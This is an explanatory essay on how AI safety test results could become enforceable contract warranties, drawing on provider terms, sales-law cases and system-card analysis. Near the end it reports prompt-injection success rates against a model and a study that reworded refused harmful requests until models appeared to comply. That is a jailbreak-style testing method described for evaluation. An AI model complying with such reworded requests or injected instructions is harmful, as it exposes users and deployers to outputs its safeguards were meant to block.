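# How to turn AI safety test results into contract warranties that can later be proved false

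## Safety tests, warranties and what AI sellers promise now

A safety evaluation is a test that measures whether, or how often, an AI system does something harmful under stated conditions. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish many of the results. A warranty is a promise in a contract that a statement is true or will be true, with a remedy for the buyer if it is not. Warranties seldom cover what safety evaluations measure. A business can read that a model gave very few harmful answers in testing and then sign terms in which the developer promises nothing about harmful answers. Turning a test result into a warranty requires a statement about the model's behaviour that a seller can afford to promise and a buyer could later prove false.

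### From a test result to a promise

An evaluation begins with inputs, which may be single questions or whole scripted conversations. Testers may write them by hand, take them from real users or have another model generate them. They feed each input to the system, which usually includes the language model (the program that produces the text), the seller's standing instructions to the model, the documents it can look up and any filter that blocks bad answers. A judge, either a person or a second language model working from a marking guide, then reads each output and decides whether it is a failure, meaning an output that meets a written definition of a harmful or forbidden result. The score is normally a failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of conversations or other units the testers chose to count.

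Developers collect these scores in a system card, the document in which they report a model's tests, limits and safeguards at release. A card may cover how often the model helps with requests for weapon-making instructions, or how well it withstands attempts to trick it. Developers write these cards for the public. A company that builds a product on the model usually adds its own instructions, data and filters, and the scores in the card come from tests without them.

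Suppose an insurer wants a support assistant to answer its policyholders' questions about cover and claims. The seller has built the assistant on a hosted language model, which runs on the model developer's computers and which the seller accesses over the internet. The seller's own safety report shows harmful answers in 3 of 1,000 test conversations. A harmful answer might be telling a man with chest pain to get his treatment approved before he calls an ambulance. The insurer wants the seller to promise harmful answers in no more than 1 in 100 conversations.

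The seller's "3 failures in 1,000 conversations" is a result. It reports what happened in one test run, and it stays true whatever the assistant does afterwards. If the assistant gave harmful answers in 500 of its first 10,000 real conversations, the insurer still could not call the report false. The requested wording, "no more than 1 in 100", allows a higher failure rate than the seller's 0.3%, but it is a claim about the system's behaviour beyond that run, including in conversations that have not happened yet. The 500 failures would be strong evidence against it. How strong depends on details the wording omits, such as which conversations count, who decided that the 500 answers were harmful, and whether the assistant was still the one the seller had tested.

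A claim in a brochure gives the insurer a right only if it amounts to a warranty, and lawyers have tests for when it does. A disclaimer is a clause in which the seller refuses to guarantee some statement or quality. Sellers use disclaimers to avoid being bound by promises they might seem to have made, and by warranties that the law reads into a sale when the parties have written nothing, such as the warranty that a product is fit for its ordinary purpose.

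### What the large providers' terms contain

Under the version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* live in November 2026, business customers receive the service and the model's outputs "as is", faults included. Anthropic declines to warrant that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". The customer must evaluate whether outputs suit its use and whether a person should review them first. The customer can recover at most the fees it paid over the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits. Anthropic does warrant that it has the authority to sign the contract and that signing breaks none of its corporate rules. The clause listing the documents that make up the whole agreement names the model pricing page but not system cards.

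OpenAI gives business customers slightly more. The May 2025 version of its services agreement warrants that the services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation", which it defines as any documentation OpenAI provides to the customer or makes publicly available. Read literally, that might include system cards, though the agreement does not mention them. This may not help a buyer much, because a system card consists largely of test results, and a service that behaves badly in June does not contradict an accurate report of a test in March. Apart from this warranty, the services come "as is", with no guarantee that content will be accurate, and the cap on liability is again roughly a year's payments.

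OpenAI kept the same warranty, disclaimer and definition in its April 2026 version for US government buyers. Its business terms still refused to guarantee accuracy in July 2026, according to *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. Google goes further for at least one experimental product, its research assistant Co-Scientist. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* make customers solely responsible for testing and verifying what Co-Scientist produces. Co-Scientist is a preview, though, and sellers of any kind of software promise little about previews.

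For *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, read the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five companies already supplied their services "as is" and disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability and accuracy. Some of the documents were general terms of use, so they are only roughly comparable to today's business agreements. The institute was responding to people who wanted the EU's AI Act to place duties only on the company at the end of the supply chain, expecting that company to then demand guarantees from its suppliers. The institute replied that the suppliers were giving no guarantees and that small buyers lacked the power to obtain any.

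In 2023, by the institute's account, Anthropic required businesses that used its models through a programming interface to cover it against essentially any claim connected with that access, even if they had broken no rule. Its current terms limit that duty to claims about the customer's own inputs and data and about forbidden uses. In return, Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that the model's outputs infringe someone's intellectual property, and the cap on liability does not apply to that promise. The promise has exceptions, but it shows that an AI developer can accept open-ended liability for what a model writes. Anthropic has not accepted the same liability for harmful answers.

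*Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties*, a short Stanford Law School commentary from November 2024, argues that developers don't offer real warranties on accuracy, safety and reliability because they have no confidence in their own products, and that they will do so only if compelled. The first claim seems hasty. ConductAtlas finds this type of disclaimer on 292 of the 352 platforms it follows, including Netflix. Online services refuse to give warranties by default, so a refusal is weak evidence that a developer doubts its product. The claim that developers will change only if compelled is harder to dismiss, because their disclaimers have changed so little in three years.

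The insurer may never read these terms, but its seller has probably agreed to something like them. If the seller promises the insurer that no more than 1 answer in 100 will be harmful, and the hosted model later gets worse and exceeds that limit, the seller owes the remedy and may recover little or nothing from the model's developer. The seller therefore has a sound commercial reason to offer "as is" terms too.

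A large customer could still, in principle, negotiate a warranty into its order form, which OpenAI ranks above its standard terms where the two conflict. In *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, an April 2026 post, lawyers at Morgan Lewis report that buyers are "increasingly unwilling to accept a warranty-free posture" where AI is embedded in core business processes. They see more deals with performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and duties to fix the system when its outputs fall short. They think the old arrangement, in which the customer paid for access and was responsible for its own use, made sense while a person made every consequential decision but fits badly now that AI systems carry out tasks themselves.

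Morgan Lewis advises clients who are negotiating such deals, but it doesn't say how many there are or quote any of the clauses, so this is a report from practitioners and not a survey. The firm also says that vendors are resisting some of the demands. The thresholds it describes are for accuracy, and an assistant can be right about nearly every policy and still say something dangerous to one caller in fifty.

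### A model contract with a blank schedule

*Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, gives a buyer's lawyer a starting template for a performance promise. The Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade association, published it in July 2026. The nine co-authors, who include lawyers at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Caterpillar and Capital One, wrote it for in-house counsel from the buyer's side, with fallback wording for points on which the seller will not move. Most of its 59 pages cover data, ownership, intellectual property, security and privacy.

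The promises about the AI's performance are in section 10, under the heading "Possible Future Issues". The heading is odd because Bridge and colleagues, in their notes to that section, call specific quantitative commitments essential for high-stakes uses such as medical decision support and hiring. Under section 10.1, the seller would warrant that outputs are materially accurate, that the service meets its levels for accuracy, speed, capacity, availability and "Safety", and that the rates of made-up answers and unnecessary refusals stay below agreed maximums. It would also promise not to make changes that materially degrade any of this. The figures belong in Exhibit A, a service level agreement (a schedule of measured performance targets with consequences for missing them).

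The exhibit defines availability precisely enough for a buyer to show, with little room for dispute, that the seller missed the target. The suggested target is 99.9% a month, calculated as total minutes minus minutes of unscheduled downtime, divided by total minutes. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the target allows about 43 minutes of unscheduled downtime. If the service was down for two hours outside the announced maintenance periods and no emergency maintenance excuses it, the seller has missed the target.

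Section 10.3 refers the reader to the exhibit for a definition of "safety", a threshold and a way to measure it, but none of the exhibit's eight parts contains any of these. In a note, Bridge and colleagues tell counsel to revise the list of commitments in section 10 to match the final exhibit. A lawyer who follows the note will have to either write a safety measure from scratch or, with much less work, strike the word "Safety" from the warranty.

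The other AI-specific measures only seem better defined. The "Hallucination Rate", for example, is the percentage of outputs with inaccurate, fabricated or unsupported claims, "measured against the validation set". A validation set is a fixed collection of test inputs, and Schedule A-1 is supposed to specify where it comes from, what it contains and how people label it. But the schedule contains only a notice, "PLACEHOLDER — TO BE DRAFTED", and a list of matters still to be written, including task categories, validation sets, metrics, and methods for measuring hallucinations and refusals. The list doesn't include a method for measuring safety. The toolkit also has clauses on keeping a model version, on service credits and on disputes over measurement, but the disputes clause relies on the same unwritten schedule.

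A smaller gap is that the accuracy warranty in section 10.1 refers to "the Documentation", which the general definitions do not define. Those definitions put system cards under "Model Documentation". A buyer who wants to hold the seller to the figures in a system card would want to clarify whether "the Documentation" includes system cards.

The toolkit is a template with obvious gaps, and it would be unfair to make too much of them. But if the insurer signed it unchanged and later found 40 harmful answers in 2,000 conversations, that 2% rate would be twice what it had wanted. The seller would have warranted a "Safety" service level, but the contract would contain no number to compare with the 2%.

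### Why sellers refuse, and what a clause has to answer

Bridge and colleagues expect sellers to resist performance figures because AI behaviour is probabilistic, the parties may dispute the measurements, and results depend on the customer's inputs, which the seller does not control. They are writing about accuracy, but these objections are sound and apply at least as strongly to harmful answers. A workable safety warranty needs to answer each one.

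A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a harmful one the next. No seller can honestly promise the insurer that a harmful answer will never appear. The toolkit advises accepting that commitments are "statistical, not absolute", and the insurer's figure of 1 in 100 is already statistical. The promise therefore has to be a rate, but someone still needs to work out what rate a test with 3 failures in 1,000 conversations can support. They also need to decide how many failures in a later test would show a broken promise and how many might be bad luck.

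Disputes over measurement are likely to be worse for safety than for accuracy. If the assistant quotes the wrong premium, the right one is on file, but two careful reviewers may disagree about whether its answer about chest pain was harmful or merely unhelpful. Because the seller's result is only 3 failures, counting one more conversation as harmful raises the failure rate by a third. Bridge and colleagues are surely right to advise the buyer to specify the measurement method in detail, but they leave that work to Schedule A-1. For safety, it means writing a definition of a failure and naming a judge.

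The most serious difficulty is that failure rates depend on the customer's inputs, which is also the best defence of the providers' standard terms. A developer that sells one model to hospitals, banks and game studios cannot know what each will ask it. The seller of the insurer's assistant is closer to its use but has the same problem on a smaller scale. Policyholders who are frightened, or who are trying to talk the assistant into approving a claim, may draw out harmful answers far more often than the 1,000 test conversations did, even if the assistant has not changed. The toolkit's remedy is to limit the commitment to designated categories of task where measurement is feasible. That helps, but a category such as "questions about claims" does not specify which questions, who asks them or in what proportions. Two insurers could buy the same assistant for the same task and see quite different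 failure rates, so the contract can fix a rate only if it describes the conversations as well as the task.

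## When a statement about test results binds the seller

A seller can give a warranty without meaning to. If the seller's presentation to the insurer included the figure "3 harmful answers in 1,000 test conversations", and the insurer bought partly because of it, American sales law might treat the figure as a contractual promise even though nobody used the word "warranty". Judges developed the rules in cases about cattle, copiers and roof panels. Most of those rules apply quite well to software, but it is uncertain whether they govern a hosted assistant, so a careful buyer will draft the contract in case they don't.

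### Fact or opinion

The basic rules are in section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute. Every US state except Louisiana has enacted the code's article on the sale of goods. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014), a seller gives an express warranty by making any "affirmation of fact or promise" that relates to the goods and becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". A description, sample or model of the goods can also create one. The seller need not say "warrant" or "guarantee", or intend to give a warranty. Mere opinion or praise, which lawyers call puffery, does not create a warranty.

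In 1980 a federal appeals court rejected about half of the eight express warranties that a trial judge had found Royal gave and broke. Syfert's *Royal Bus. Machines Inc. v. Lorraine Corp* reproduces the judgment. Royal had sold 128 copying machines to a dealer, Michael Booher, over 18 months. The appeals court held that Royal was only giving opinions when it said that the machines were "of high quality", that they seldom needed repair and that Booher would make substantial profits. It also held that Royal's statements that spare parts were readily available and that supplies would cost half a cent a copy were not facts about the machines themselves.

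Other statements could be warranties. Royal had said that the machines had been "extensively tested" and were ready to market, and that they were safe and could not cause fires. It had also said that maintenance would cost no more than half a cent a copy, and that one model would need a service call every 7,000 to 9,000 copies on average. This last statement is very close to a failure rate, because it gives the average number of service calls for a given amount of use. The claim that repairs were "very low" in frequency was about much the same thing, but the court found it too vague to be binding.

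The court's test was whether the seller "asserts a fact of which the buyer is ignorant" or gives an opinion on something about which it has no special knowledge. In a computer-sale case archived by the Caselaw Access Project, an Illinois court used the same idea to explain an earlier ruling that a salesman's advice on operating a machine safely was no warranty, because he knew no more about the subject than the buyer did. The insurer's seller does know more than the insurer, since it ran the 1,000 conversations and has the transcripts, while the insurer has only the total.

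A number does not necessarily create a warranty if the seller presents it as an estimate. The judges in Royal cited a Georgia case in which a gas company's representative predicted a laundry's monthly gas bill. He gave no warranty, because he called his figures estimates and never guaranteed that the bill would stay below $230.50. A seller that writes "we estimate a failure rate below 1%" could make the same argument. The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, decides whether a statement is fact or opinion, so neither side can be sure of the answer in advance.

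Courts allow for what a trade can achieve when they interpret a seller's description. The *Sales and Leases Outline* adapts a 2006 Iowa case about "minced pimento-stuffed olives", some of which still had pits. Pitting machines always miss a few, and government standards let sellers call olives "pitted" when up to 1.3% had pits, so the description did not promise that every olive would be pit-free. A court might well be as forgiving about one bad answer from a "safe" support assistant. But sellers of support assistants have no tolerance as settled as the olive trade's official one, so the parties are left to write their own into the contract.

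The rule on samples is a weak basis for a warranty about a failure rate, even when the buyer has tried the product first. An insurer that tested the assistant for a week and saw no harmful answers could argue that the trial version was a model to which the delivered version must conform. But an assistant that gives harmful answers in 2% of conversations has more than a one-in-three chance of giving none in 50 conversations, so a trial of that size could show no harmful answers even if the rate were twice what the insurer wants.

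A seller may also adopt someone else's figures, for example by copying a safety score from the model developer's system card into its own proposal to the insurer. The case notes in OregonLaws' *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample* include a 1977 Oregon decision, Autzen v. Taylor Lumber Sales, which held that a seller who brings a third party's statement into the bargaining can make it the seller's own warranty. The insurer could therefore have a claim against the seller for the developer's score, even if the developer promised the seller nothing.

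### What the buyer knew

Booher won at trial, but Royal appealed, and the appeals court ordered a new trial on the warranties because the trial judge had not asked whether the surviving statements were part of the basis of the bargain for each purchase. Booher had learned a great deal about the copiers over 18 months. If his own experience had taught him that a statement was untrue, that statement could not be part of the basis of the bargain for any later purchase.

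American courts disagree about how much a buyer must have relied on a statement (Murray, 2019, *Drafting Landmines*). The New York Court of Appeals' *CBS v. Ziff-Davis Publ. Co.* (1990) is the leading decision for buyers who doubt a seller's statement. CBS agreed to pay $362.5 million for 12 consumer magazines, and Ziff-Davis warranted the accuracy of their financial reports. After the contract was signed but before the sale closed, CBS's accountants concluded that the reports were wrong. Ziff-Davis denied this and threatened to sue if CBS pulled out. The two sides agreed in writing that neither was giving up any rights, then completed the sale.

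The lower courts dismissed CBS's warranty claim because CBS had not believed the figures. A majority of the Court of Appeals reinstated the claim, holding that CBS needed to show that it had bought Ziff-Davis's promise that the figures were true, not that it had believed them. A promise to compensate the buyer if a fact proves false is most useful to a buyer who has doubts. Judge Bellacosa dissented because he thought that CBS had relied on its own investigation and could have refused to close.

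Federal judges later narrowed the rule, notably in Galli v. Metz (1992). If a buyer learns from the seller that a warranted fact is untrue and still completes the purchase, it may lose the claim unless it expressly preserves its rights. Kwestel argues in *Express Warranty as Contractual* that courts should decide such cases by a consistent contract approach, starting from CBS's principle that a warranty is a term like any other.

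These cases create a problem for the insurer when it renews its subscription. Suppose the seller promises a failure rate of no more than 1%, the insurer's records show 2% over a year, and the insurer renews on the same terms. The seller will argue, as in Royal, that the insurer knew the promise was false when it made the new bargain. CBS would help the insurer only partly, because the buyer in that case began to have doubts after it had signed. Ziff-Davis had agreed that its warranties would survive "notwithstanding any investigation made by or on behalf of the other party". The insurer should ask for a similar clause and for express wording that renewal does not waive the promise, particularly if the seller's terms also require the insurer to check the assistant's outputs.

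### A specific promise against a general disclaimer

Under section 2-316 of the Code, the large AI providers' "as is" clauses do not necessarily defeat a claim based on a safety report. The text in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* requires courts to read words that create an express warranty and words that limit it as consistent "wherever reasonable". If that is impossible, the limitation is "inoperative". The official comments in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* say the section deals principally with contracts that try to exclude "all warranties, express or implied". The comments to section 2-313, which the D.C. Council publishes with its code, base express warranties on the terms the parties actually bargained over and treat a standard-form disclaimer as "repugnant" to those terms.

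Consolidated Data Terminals v. Applied Digital Data Systems, a 1983 federal appeal, applied this to computer equipment. The facts come from Casebriefs' *Consolidated Data Terminals v. Applied Digital Data Systems, Inc*. The manufacturer's written specifications gave its new terminals a speed of 19,200 baud, or 1,920 characters a second. None could reach that speed, and as many as a quarter did not work at all on delivery. The trial court found a breach of warranty, and the appeals court agreed that a general disclaimer could not override the stated speed. The manufacturer had also called the terminals "inherently reliable" while it was already receiving reports of failures, so that phrase became part of a fraud claim.

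A court reached the same result in a case about pumps that LexisNexis describes. The manufacturer, Flowserve, had promised to achieve a required flow rate, but its contract also contained a disclaimer. The court could not reconcile the two, so it did not enforce the disclaimer. A promised rate of harmful answers should also prevail over a disclaimer if it is equally definite.

The proviso matters because section 2-316 is subject to the parol evidence rule, under which a final written contract can exclude earlier statements that contradict it. Sellers strengthen this protection with an integration clause, which declares that the document contains the whole agreement. In *Oral Express Warranties*, Nowka (2015) describes how disputes usually arise: a seller makes an oral promise during negotiations, the parties sign a standard form that omits it, and the seller later relies on the form's disclaimer,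 its integration clause or both. Nowka thinks courts have been "too willing" to accept these defences. This suggests that such cases tend to favour sellers, whatever the better reading of the Code.

A written safety report is easier to prove than a salesperson's spoken remark, but the integration clause may still exclude it. A court can find that the seller published "3 in 1,000" but that the figure never became a term of the contract. The insurer can easily avoid this dispute by copying the sentence it wants to rely on into the order form, or by attaching the report and having the seller warrant specific statements in it.

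"As is" clauses work much better against implied warranties, which the law adds to a sale automatically, than against express ones. The implied warranty of merchantability promises that goods are of ordinary quality and fit for their ordinary purposes. The implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose arises when the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer relies on the seller's skill to choose suitable goods. A seller can exclude merchantability with a conspicuous written disclaimer that names it, and the words "as is" will normally exclude both warranties.

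An insurer whose contract left the implied warranties in place might still get little from them. In Royal, Booher lost on merchantability because he produced no evidence of the standards in the copier trade. The insurer would have to show what rate of harmful answers is ordinary for support assistants, and agreed figures seem hard to find. A fitness claim is more plausible, since the seller knows that worried policyholders will use the assistant. But if the insurer ran its own trials and wrote its own instructions, the seller will argue that it relied on its own judgment.

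### Notice and the future

Under section 2-607 of the Code, a buyer that has accepted goods loses every remedy for a breach unless it notifies the seller within a reasonable time after it "discovers or should have discovered" the breach. The New York Courts applied this rule in a dispute over heating oil. Under the New Jersey Courts' model instruction, jurors who find that the notice came too late must decide for the seller without considering damages.

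It is hard to say when the insurer should have discovered that a failure rate was too high, because no single conversation shows that the rate has passed 1%. The insurer's staff might see two harmful answers in January and five in February, and realise in April that the rate has been too high since the new year. The seller could then argue that the insurer should have discovered the breach in February. The insurer can protect itself by reporting harmful answers as it finds them, and by negotiating for the notice period to start at a defined event, such as the delivery of a monthly count.

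Section 2-725 gives a buyer four years to sue, normally starting when the seller delivers the goods, even if the buyer doesn't know of the breach. If a warranty "explicitly extends to future performance", and the buyer must wait for that performance to discover a breach, the four years start when the buyer discovers the breach or should have done. Courts tend to read "explicitly" strictly. A promise that an assistant "will give" harmful answers in no more than 1 in 100 conversations "in each month of the three-year term" plainly covers the future, but with "gives" in place of "will give" and no stated term, it may cover only the assistant as delivered.

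For hosted software, the choice of tense affects whether the promise covers later declines in performance, as well as the deadline. The judges in Royal remarked that goods must be defective on delivery for there to be a breach, and that later damage from a buyer's abuse or neglect does not count. But a hosted assistant can get worse in its tenth month because of a model update, without any neglect by the insurer. If the promise covered only the first day, the seller may still have kept it.

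The same judges accepted that a prediction can be a warranty. They cited decisions that upheld warranties that cows would give six gallons of milk a day and that roof panels would not turn black after years of exposure. A seller's statement is therefore not an opinion merely because it concerns the future.

### Software that nobody delivers

All these sections belong to the Code's article on sales, which covers goods, roughly meaning movable things. Courts have often treated software on a disk as goods, but the insurer gets only access to a hosted assistant, which many courts would call a service. Other courts ask whether goods or services predominate in a mixed contract, or apply the sales rules by analogy. Whether the sales rules apply can therefore depend on the state and the wording of the contract.

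If the Code does not apply, the insurer loses the implied warranties of quality and the statutory rule that makes some disclaimers inoperative. It also becomes harder to turn a statement in a brochure into a contract term. A promise in the signed contract is still enforceable under ordinary contract law, as in CBS v. Ziff-Davis, where the court applied contract principles to a sale of businesses. The parties would be sensible to write out whatever the Code might have supplied: that the figure is a warranty, that it prevails over the disclaimer, how long the warranty lasts and how to give notice.

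An international sale may fall under the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods instead. Article 35 requires goods to match the quality and description in the contract, to suit their ordinary purposes and any particular purpose the buyer made known, and to have the qualities of any sample. It has no separate category of express warranty, so a court asks what the contract required. If the buyer knew or must have known of a defect when it signed, the seller is not liable for that defect under the article's implied standards, such as fitness for ordinary purposes. The convention excludes contracts that are mainly for services, so it is again unclear whether hosted software is covered. Businesses also often opt out of the convention.

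The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and digital services avoids the problem by covering both. A supplier must provide what the contract describes and the quality a consumer can reasonably expect, given public statements by the supplier or by companies further up the chain. For a continuous service, the duty lasts as long as the supply does. A supplier can depart from the expected quality only if the consumer expressly and separately accepts that particular departure, so a general "as is" clause would fail. The insurer would want rules close to these, but the directive protects consumers and the insurer is a business, so it would benefit only if national law extended the protection to companies.

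### Duties that survive a disclaimer

A seller can promise very little in a contract, but it still may not mislead people about its tests. Someone who knowingly makes a false statement of fact to win a sale commits fraud, and an "as is" clause does not excuse it. Sellers have a partial defence in some states. Delaware courts, for example, will often enforce a clause in which the buyer itself declares that it relied on nothing outside the contract.

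Delaware has also begun to deal with exaggerated claims about AI. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a ruling by Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, the state's business court. She granted partial summary judgment in a case about a company's AI. According to Bloomberg, a company that presents its AI as a working product to attract investment cannot always dismiss the claim as puffery if the product does not work. The ruling is very probably *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak ("Itzik") On, et al* (2026), a letter decision on eight motions. McCormick addressed the letter to the defendants personally, which suggests that they had no lawyer, so it may be a weaker precedent than the headline implies. It is also easier to determine whether a product exists than whether it fails in 1% or 3% of conversations.

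Saying "we believe" gives a seller limited protection. In Omnicare (2015), a case about a company's statement that it believed its contracts were lawful, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. Investors may still have a claim if the company left out facts about the basis for its opinion and the omission made the statement misleading. Under similar reasoning, a seller that says "we believe harmful answers are rare" would have a weak defense if its own unpublished test had found that 5% of answers were harmful. Omnicare is a securities case, though, so a software buyer would have to sue under some other law.

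Investors in the American pharmacy chain CVS have made a related argument, alleging that the company concealed how far its profits depended on its use of AI. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reports that a New York federal judge dismissed part of the case but let it continue on "actionable half-truths". The judge was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead. A safety report can also contain a half-truth, for example if the seller advertises 3 failures in 1,000 but leaves out a second test in which the assistant did much worse with callers who were ill.

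Deceptive-practice laws apply even without a contract. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits statements and omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and the commission does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive them. The commission's long-standing policy requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. If an advertisement refers to tests, the advertiser must have at least the level of evidence the advertisement implies. The commission relied on this requirement in its 2025 order against Workado over the advertised accuracy of an AI-text detector. Texas settled with Pieces Technologies in 2024 over the company's claims about how rarely its medical software made things up.

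The advertising rule requires a seller to have evidence when it makes a claim, so even a true claim can break the rule if the seller had none. A warranty instead depends on how the product turns out, and an honest seller can breach one after excellent testing if the product is worse than the seller promised. The insurer cannot sue under the federal act, which the commission enforces, and the commission is unlikely to take much interest in a large company's software contract. States have their own versions of the act, and some allow businesses to sue.

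California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has, since January 2026, prohibited frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the prohibition also covers statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. Broadly, it is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident through listed dangers such as help with biological weapons. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances does not break the rule. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them.

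SB 53 would not directly help the insurer. A bad answer about chest pain falls far below the law's threshold, and the seller probably doesn't train frontier models. The law gives developers a reason to be careful about one part of a system card, and a disclaimer in a customer's contract can't remove that reason. It leaves more ordinary failures to contracts and consumer law.

### Four ways to word the insurer's promise

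If the seller offers the insurer "safe AI that your policyholders can trust", a court would very likely treat this as puffery, like the "high quality" of Royal's copiers. But Royal's claim that its machines were safe could be a warranty, because Royal added that they could not cause fires. Marketing copy can likewise commit a company to more than its lawyers would accept. If the seller's marketing team wrote "safe: it will never tell a customer to delay emergency care", they would be promising that a particular harm would never happen, and a single answer from the AI could break that promise.

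"We believe harmful answers are very rare" is hardly better for the insurer. "Very rare" is as vague as Royal's "very low" frequency of repairs, and "we believe" marks the whole sentence as opinion. The insurer might have a claim if the seller did not believe the statement or was hiding a bad test, but it would have to find that out. A high failure rate in ordinary use would not be enough to support a claim.

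The seller might offer its result instead: "In our March test, the assistant gave harmful answers in 3 of 1,000 conversations." If the seller warrants this statement of fact, the insurer has a remedy if the seller miscounted, left out bad runs or tested a different assistant. The insurer may want to argue that the sentence also describes how the assistant will behave. A Texas decision that Royal's judges cited gives this argument some support. It upheld a warranty that tests showed no deterioration in roof panels after five years of normal use. But the panel seller had itself extended its result to normal use. The sentence about March does not, and a court can easily read it as consistent with a clause disclaiming any promise about future answers. The disclaimer would then stand under the same rule that defeats one in the case of the 19,200-baud terminals.

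Finally, the seller might agree that "in each calendar month of the term, the assistant will give harmful answers in no more than 1 in 100 conversations with policyholders". This is a promise about the product, with a number and a period, so a court should not treat it as opinion. A general disclaimer would contradict it and should fail if the Code applies, although the insurer would still be wise to state which clause prevails. The insurer would also have to show that the failures had a cause for which the seller was responsible. The judges in Royal would not let a buyer recover where a cause outside the seller's responsibility was just as likely, and they were troubled by Booher's modifications to his machines. An insurer that had rewritten the assistant's instructions could expect to be asked whether its changes caused the harmful answers.

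The sentence binds the seller, but it may commit the seller to something the seller did not intend. Read literally, it limits how many harmful answers actually occur in a month. If the insurer has 400 conversations in June and 5 contain harmful answers, the rate is 1.25% and the seller has broken its promise. But an assistant with an underlying failure rate of 0.8%, which is within the limit, would by chance produce 5 or more failures in about one in five months of that size.

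## Turning a safety report into claims that can be tested

The insurer based its monthly limit on its own needs, and the seller's safety report may contain little that supports it, so it is easier to start from the report. The insurer's lawyer, with help from someone who understands the tests, can mark every statement in the report about how the assistant behaves and write beside each one the observation that would show it to be false. If nobody can think of such an observation, the parties should rewrite the statement or leave it out of the contract, because the insurer could never prove a breach.

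### Marking the claims

The seller's report might also contain the claim "The assistant always sends people with emergency symptoms to emergency services." A single bad answer would refute this, so a prudent seller would not warrant it in that form. The claim "A safety filter screens every answer" is harder to check, because the insurer sees only the answers and cannot tell whether the filter ran. The insurer would need access to the seller's logs, or a promise about the answers themselves. No observation could refute "The assistant handles sensitive questions responsibly" until someone defines responsible handling.

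Real system cards contain similar sentences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledges in its summary that the model is somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. It adds that Anthropic's safeguards close the gap in practice. Evidence could refute that claim, and the card may already contain some. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, persistent attackers succeeded 57% of the time against Opus 4.8 when it was operating a computer with safeguards on, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic could reply that it meant its products as a whole, which would be hard to disprove because the claim names no setting.

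OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) makes a claim that is even harder to refute, that GPT-5.5 "performs on par with" its predecessor on difficult prompts about prohibited content. The share of acceptable answers about extremism fell from 100% to 92.5%, while the share for violence rose from 83.1% to 84.6%. OpenAI adds that the falls are not statistically significant "for most categories". It does not say how large a fall would mean the models were no longer on par, so a buyer could not name a result that would prove the claim false.

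In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) extracted findings from 373 studies of AI testing and safety. They recorded each test score with the version of the test and the conditions under which it was run, and each attack result with the model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. Where a study left these details out, they kept only a narrower claim without the number. The insurer's lawyer could follow the same rule. If the seller's report does not say who judged the 1,000 conversations, the lawyer should mark "3 in 1,000" as incomplete and ask who did.

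### Two system cards put to the test

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called LEST to extract testable claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A program pulled 178 candidate statements from the sections on mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and bias. Three researchers read every statement and settled disagreements by majority vote. They removed future plans, advice to users and descriptions of how a test worked, which left 56 safety claims. They defined claims broadly, including reported scores and statements about training.

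Moshood and colleagues judged that 29 of the 56 claims could be tested by sending prompts to the model. A claim qualified if it contained a measurable rate, or if someone could write a prompt whose answer would objectively confirm or contradict it. Anthropic's card had 20 testable claims out of 31, and OpenAI's had 9 out of 25. Of the 27 claims that didn't qualify, 18 concerned the model's internal workings or a testing process that outsiders cannot observe. Six concerned a single component, such as a filter, in isolation. No prompt could settle the last three. The researchers assumed a tester who can only send prompts, so a contract that gives the buyer a right to inspect logs and transcripts could make some of the 27 testable too.

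They then looked for existing tests of the 29 claims in SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts) with 440 unsafe requests. They selected 97 requests that fitted the three subjects and that a model should refuse. Of the 29 claims, 17 had at least one relevant request among the 97 and 12 had none, even though the requests covered the same broad subjects. A seller that reports a good score on a "mental health benchmark" may therefore have tested none of the specific claims it makes about mental health.

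A harmful answer does not contradict every claim about safety. Moshood and colleagues cite the claim that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", which a harmful answer would support. They found 11 claims for which refusal was the right test, meaning that complying with a harmful request would count against the claim. The benchmark covered 9 of these.

Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 requests as originally worded. The researchers' program then reworded the requests in seven ways, for example by substituting synonyms, paraphrasing, changing "I" to "a person" or replacing one ethnic group with another. It filtered out ungrammatical versions and near-duplicates, and the researchers sent the remaining 1,836 variants to both models. Three automated judges voted on each answer and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed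 to comply with a variant.

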